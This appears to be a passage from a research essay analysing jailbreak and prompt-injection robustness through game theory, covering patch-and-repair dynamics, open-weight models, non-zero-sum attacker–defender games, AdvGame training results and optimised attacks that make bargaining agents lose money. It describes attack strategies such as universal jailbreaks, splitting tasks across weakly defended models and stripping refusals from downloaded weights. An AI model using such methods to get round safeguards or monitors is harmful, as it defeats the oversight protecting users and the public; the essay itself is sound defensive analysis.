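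The calculation also assumes that passing one barrier doesn't help with the next. A jailbreak that worked at every step would reduce the four barriers to one and return the attacker's chance to 20%. This may be why OpenAI put so much of its testing into universal jailbreaks. The 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search equal about 80 years on one processor of the type OpenAI uses as its unit. If each GPU-hour cost a dollar, the search would have cost 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate, though the methods are too different for the ratio to mean much.

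Barriers also hinder ordinary users. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but also interfere with some legitimate work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Attackers can too, but this helps them less, provided the weaker model can't do the harmful part.

An attacker may also split the chain of steps between models, using a well-defended model for the steps that look innocent and a poorly defended one for the rest, and no single developer's safeguards cover that case.

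### Repair

In the last part of its argument, OpenAI says it will reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again, and will keep its automated search running for as long as the model is in use.

Once a developer does this, the defender is a stateful system instead of a fixed policy, and each patch starts a new search. The attacker can no longer use the patched jailbreak but can apply what they learned from finding it to the new version, which nobody has tested for long.

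Speed matters on both sides. Suppose attackers take an average time S to find a working jailbreak, the developer takes an average time F to notice and fix it, and the attackers then begin again. Over a long period, the share of time in which they have a working jailbreak is

F / (S + F)

If repairs take a day and attackers search around the clock, this share is 99% when a search takes ten minutes, 77% when it takes seven hours, and 3% when it takes 30 days. UK AISI's fortyfold improvement would therefore have reduced the share only modestly, unless repairs also became faster. With one-hour repairs and a seven-hour search, the share would be about 13%.

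F includes the time before the developer notices the jailbreak. If an attacker uses one undetected for three months, F is at least three months, however quickly engineers then fix it. Bounty programmes can shorten this delay by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. They are less effective against attackers who value the jailbreak more than the bounty, or who keep a second one in reserve.

A patch's value also depends on how many jailbreaks it stops. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against the two weakest models it tested. If a model had 300, all equally easy to find, fixing one would raise the average cost of finding another by about 0.3%. To raise that cost from $58 to $14,000, a developer would have to eliminate all but about one in 240. Patching jailbreaks one at a time is hopeless at that ratio, but a fix that stops a whole class could eliminate most of them at once. FAR.AI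 thinks such fixes are available, since every weakness it found belongs to a known class that some other developer already defends against.

OpenAI's own test scores give some idea of how well a model's resistance extends beyond attacks its developer already knows. One test uses known prompt injections in connectors, which link a model to outside services. Another uses stronger injections, in largely the same format, during web searches and calls to other software. A perfect score on either test is 1.

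| Model | Known injections | Stronger injections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.2 had nearly solved the first test while still doing badly on the second. The settings differ, so the strength of the attacks may not explain the whole gap. But scores on the second test rise with each model, which suggests that resistance generalises to some extent, with a delay. Even the 0.910 comes from attacks that OpenAI already had. The repaired Go programs beat every old adversary but lost to new ones, which is a reason not to treat 0.910 as a measure of how a new attacker would fare.

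Developers differ in whether they repair known weaknesses. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after FAR.AI researchers told them about problems. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with a weakness that had been public since the previous version, so S for a model like V4-Pro is the time it takes to find the weakness on social media.

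### Models that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer ban attackers or repair the copies they hold. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, so d is zero, and in the ban model an attacker with any chance of success will eventually succeed. The developer can release a better version but can't make anyone switch to it. According to UK AISI, users can also remove a model's trained refusals cheaply and turn off any separate filters. Davies estimates that models with public weights are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

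The theorem about fixed policies fits downloaded models best. A downloaded model is frozen, its user can wipe its memory before every attempt, and an attacker can study its full policy offline, as the proof allows. The bound holds but is useless, because p is close to 1. If the attacker edits the weights, the bound no longer holds, because the attacker is changing the defender's policy. A closed model with bans and weekly patches fits the theorem's assumptions much less well, but is much harder to misuse.

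The remaining option is to limit what a successful attacker gets. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried this by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing the weights. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts have a great advantage over refusals because a jailbreak can't undo them, but they removed only a small part of the new model's gain over Kimi K3.

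Kimi K3 was limited more by its ability than by its safeguards. US and UK government testers found that the safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, according to NIST. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

That gap in ability makes the safeguards on closed models valuable. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know a dangerous capability is coming but few attackers can use it. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare for attacks. The buffer ends when a model with public weights catches up, regardless of the closed models' exploitability.

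UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. A closed model's safeguard that takes an attacker a year to defeat therefore protects the public for at most about seven months, if the attacker is willing to wait for an open-weight model with similar skills.

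## Whether attacker and defender are playing a zero-sum game at all

Attackers who pay for accounts and computing time want something in return, and it isn't necessarily whatever would do the most damage. Exploitability doesn't account for this difference, because it measures a policy's shortfall from the game value, a concept from zero-sum games. If attacks on deployed models aren't zero-sum, it is unclear what the shortfall should be measured from.

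### When only harm counts

If only breaches count, a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, and any other model's exploitability is p, the probability that the best possible attempt results in a breach.

The equilibrium adds no information beyond p. In poker, an equilibrium policy specifies how often to bluff, which is very hard to work out. Here, the equilibrium policy is to refuse everything, which is easy to work out but which nobody would want to use. A researcher might as well call p the worst-case breach rate and not use game theory.

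### Counting ordinary users

A more sensible score also gives the defender credit for being useful. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 messages come from ordinary users and one comes from an attacker. A helpful answer adds 1, a refusal adds 0, and a breach subtracts 100. A model that refuses everything scores 0, while one that answers everything scores at least 999 − 100 = 899. The refusing model now falls at least 899 short of what a defender could guarantee, even though nobody can breach it.

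But if the penalty for a breach were 2,000, answering everything could score as low as −1,001, and refusing everything would be safer. Two developers who set different penalties for a breach will therefore calculate different exploitabilities for the same model, and may also disagree about which of two models is better.

The payoffs in this example don't add up to zero, because the defender gains from helping ordinary users at nobody's expense. This alone changes little in the theory, because the attacker can't affect how well the model serves ordinary users. An attacker who wants as many breaches as possible therefore still picks the attack that is worst for the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) calls games of this kind strategically zero-sum, and they keep most of the useful properties of zero-sum games.

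### When the two sides value harms differently

The theory has more problems if attackers and defenders value harms differently. Suppose a company's assistant has access to customer records and discount codes. A monitor can watch only one of the two during each attempt, and it stops any attack on the one it is watching. Losing the records would cost the company 10 and losing the codes would cost it 1, but the attacker can sell either for 1. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

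| Monitor watches | Attack on records | Attack on codes |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Codes | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has one Nash equilibrium. The monitor watches each target half the time, so the attacker does equally well with either. The attacker goes for the records with probability 1/11, so the defender does equally well watching either. The defender loses an average of 10/11 (about 0.91) per attempt.

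But the defender's policy doesn't guarantee that figure. An attacker who always went for the records would earn 0.5 per attempt, the same as at equilibrium, but the defender would lose 5. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where an equilibrium policy guarantees the game value against every opponent.

The defender can ignore what the attacker wants and choose the policy with the best worst-case payoff, called a maximin policy. In this game, that means the monitor watches the records 10 times out of 11, and the average loss is 0.91 whichever target the attacker chooses. This policy guarantees the defender's equilibrium payoff, which the equilibrium policy itself does not. Tennenholtz (2011) shows in *Competitive Safety Analysis* that the same is true in several classical computer-science problems.

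The maximin payoff also provides a baseline for exploitability in games that aren't zero-sum. The 50–50 policy can lose 5 per attempt, which is 4.09 more than the maximin policy's worst-case loss of 0.91. This calculation uses only the defender's payoffs, so it assumes the attacker wants to hurt the defender as much as possible, whether or not any real attacker does.

### Moving first

A company releases a model and attackers then study it, so the defender moves first. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a policy and the follower observes it and responds.

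In a zero-sum game, moving first is no disadvantage if the leader can randomise. In matching pennies, a player who had to announce heads or tails would lose every round, but one who announced a fair coin flip would average 0. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, points out that the leader must commit to the probabilities, not to the result of a coin flip. A model with public weights meets this condition if attackers can see the probability of each response but can't predict which one the model will give.

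In other games, moving first can be an advantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can randomise does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. In the monitor example, the defender could announce that it will watch the records slightly more than half the time. The attacker would then do slightly better by targeting the codes, and the defender would lose about 0.5 per attempt instead of 0.91.

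A leader may even do best with an action that would otherwise be a mistake. Conitzer gives this example, with the leader's payoff first.

| Leader | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the leader 1 more than down. So if the players move at the same time, the leader chooses up, the follower chooses left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing down slightly more than half the time, the follower still chooses right and the leader gets almost 2.5.

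Security agencies have used this theory to schedule checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on flights. Korzhyk and colleagues asked what happens if the attackers don't observe the schedule. They prove that the best policy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium policy if the attacker strikes only one target and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

The result can fail if the attacker strikes several targets at once. In one of their examples, a guard covers one of three targets and the attacker strikes two. The defender loses 11 if the most sensitive target is struck, or 10 if the guard is there. A strike on either of the others loses the defender 3, or nothing if the guard is there. A defender whose policy is visible guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, which is enough to make the attacker strike the other two. If the policy is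 hidden, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter the attacker and reduces the loss by only 1, so at equilibrium the defender never guards it. These payoffs give an average loss of 5 with a visible policy and 12.5 with a hidden one. A popular chatbot faces many attackers at once, so it may be closer to this example than to the single-target theorem, though nobody has tested the comparison.

To benefit from moving first, the leader has to know what the follower wants. The defender that watches the records just over half the time expects to lose about 0.5 per attempt, but would lose nearly 5 to someone who attacked the records out of spite. A public chatbot's attackers may include fraudsters, spies and bored teenagers. Its developer doesn't know how many there are of each, but the maximin policy's guarantee covers all of them.

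### AdvGame

Most games used for safety training are zero-sum, including Self-RedTeam, whose theorem guarantees a safe response to every prompt at equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) argues that safety training should not be zero-sum. Its method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender as separate language models. In each round, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its meaning, and the defender sees only the rewritten version. The defender earns a reward for answering harmless requests helpfully and for responding to harmful ones with safe, related information.

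In a zero-sum version, the attacker would succeed whenever the defender did badly, so it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad response to both harmless and harmful requests. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy to teach the defender much. In AdvGame, the attacker instead earns a reward if the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

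The table shows the share of harmful requests on which attacks succeeded against three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR, TAP and GCG are established attack methods that adapt to the defender.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of known attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| PAIR (readable text) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP (readable text) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
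| GCG (unreadable text) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks, which it was designed to resist, and slightly worse against GCG. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered on one set, from 98.8% to 69.9%, but raised it on another, from 84.4% to 88.0%.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing the payoffs, because none of the comparisons changed only the payoffs. AdvGame also compares responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and it generates its training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model. The variant most like Self-RedTeam kept the new payoffs and the separate attacker but scored responses individually and used a different training algorithm. Known attacks succeeded against it 14.9% of the time, much closer to Self-RedTeam's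 16.8% than to AdvGame's 4.7%.

Paulus and colleagues also observe that each prompt has a best response whoever wrote it, so the defender's best policy doesn't depend on the attacker's. If that's right, the defender isn't really playing a game against the attacker.

However, the best response in this argument depends on whether the original request was harmful, which the defender can't see. A student and a poisoner may ask the same chemistry question in the same words. The best response then depends on how many of the people asking are poisoners, and attackers can influence that by choosing questions that students also ask.

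### When the payoff is money

Payoffs are easier to compare when both sides are trying to make money. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had AI agents negotiate and bid in four simple games:

- **Ultimatum bargaining:** two agents negotiate how to split 100, and each has a cost of 30 if they reach a deal.
- **First-price auction:** two agents bid for an item worth 30 to each, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.
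- **Bilateral trade:** a buyer who values something at 80 negotiates with a seller whose cost is 40.
- **Public project:** a project worth 70 to each of two agents goes ahead if they contribute at least 100 between them.

GPT-5.2 played the attacker against six target models. A search program wrote variations of the attacker's instructions, tried them against a fixed target, and kept those that produced the most profit. The program didn't need a list of known attacks or a model to grade the results, because the rules of each game determine the profit. Wang and colleagues compared the attacker's average profit over 20 games before and after this search. These are the results for ultimatum bargaining.

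| Target | Attacker's profit before | Attacker's profit after | Gain | Target's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | −13.10 |

All six targets lost money on average, although any of them could have left with 0. The attacker also gained in the other games, by 6.00 to 22.90 in the auction, 18.90 to 31.15 in bilateral trade and 10.25 to 55.50 in the public project. There, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time for a project worth 70 to it.

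The bargaining results also show why it matters that the game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, ranking targets by the attacker's profit would always give the same order as ranking them by their own losses. Here, a deal leaves 40 to share after costs, and no deal leaves nothing. For the first five targets, the attacker's and target's profits add up to 40, so they must have made a deal every time. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which implies deals in 13 of the 20 games, with GPT-5.2 losing about 20 per deal on average. The attacker earned less from GPT-5.2 than from Kimi-K2, but GPT-5.2 lost more than five times as much as Kimi-K2. GPT-5.2 was therefore the most robust of the six by the attacker's profit but second by its own losses.

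The gains in the table compare the attacker with its own earlier results, so they aren't exploitabilities. To find a target's exploitability, we need to know the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. In this game that is 0, since a target can refuse every deal but can't make the other side agree to a good one. GPT-OSS-120B's exploitability is therefore at least 25. It is at most 30, because the worst possible deal gives the target nothing and leaves it with its cost of 30.

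A bargaining agent that refuses every offer is perfectly safe but useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The bargaining agent could instead accept any split that gives it more than 30, which is just as safe and still lets it make money. A chatbot has no rule this simple, because it can't always tell from a request how much harm an answer would do.

Wang and colleagues also had each target write rules for itself based on its worst games. With these rules, every target made a profit in ultimatum bargaining against the same attacker. In preliminary tests across the games, most of the improved targets also withstood attackers re-optimised against them, but a few needed further rounds of improvement.

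### Whether success rates measure the same thing

Most attacks on chatbots have no obvious price, so researchers compare attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are meaningless. A success rate estimates a probability that depends on the harmful requests in the test, the definition of success, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how the researchers count repeated attempts. If two studies differ in any of these, they may be estimating different probabilities, and larger samples won't make their results comparable.

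In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, while an older one succeeded on 31% with only one response scored per request. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much difference extra attempts can make. They sent unaltered requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreaks reached 88% with about as many attempts, though with a different grader.

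Grading errors can also create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the grader counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The first model looks less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on it.

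Changing the grader can change which model appears more vulnerable. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, one grader gave attack success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another gave 64% and 36%.

Some of the test requests may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten political requests that one test labels harmful and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

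This objection also applies to exploitability, because a worst-case breach rate depends on which requests and outcomes count. Even if two studies use the same definitions, each gives only a lower limit on its model's worst case, so comparing them doesn't show which worst case is higher. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. A single breach that people have checked is enough to show that, whatever the success rate.

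### A loss function and a list of attacks

A defender of worst-case analysis can reply that it doesn't need an equilibrium or any knowledge of what attackers want. It needs only a list A of permitted attacks and a loss function L(σ, a), which gives the average loss when policy σ faces attack a. The worst-case loss is then

W(σ) = max over a in A of L(σ, a)

By the same proof as before, a memoryless defender's expected total loss over k attempts is at most k × W(σ) if every attempt uses an attack in A. This holds whether the attackers want money, information or revenge. Researchers can also compare two models if they use the same list of attacks and the same loss function for both.

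This seems to me a good answer to the complaint that there is no game value, but the result depends entirely on which attacks A includes. Adding attacks to A can raise W(σ) but never lower it. In the AdvGame results for Qwen2.5-7B, the most successful of the three adaptive attacks that wrote readable text worked on 11.3% of requests. Adding GCG raises the highest known rate to 25.3%. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left attacks like GCG out of their training, so they knew where to look for this weakness. Nobody can test an attack surface that nobody has thought of, and a developer may create one after testing by giving the model a new tool.

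A developer can sometimes limit the damage from attacks without listing them. In ultimatum bargaining, no message can make an agent lose more than 30, even though nobody knows every message that might persuade it to accept a bad deal. Similarly, if a payment system lets an agent spend at most $100 per task and the agent can't change that limit, no prompt can make it spend more. The limit covers only spending, though, so the agent could still leak its user's private data.
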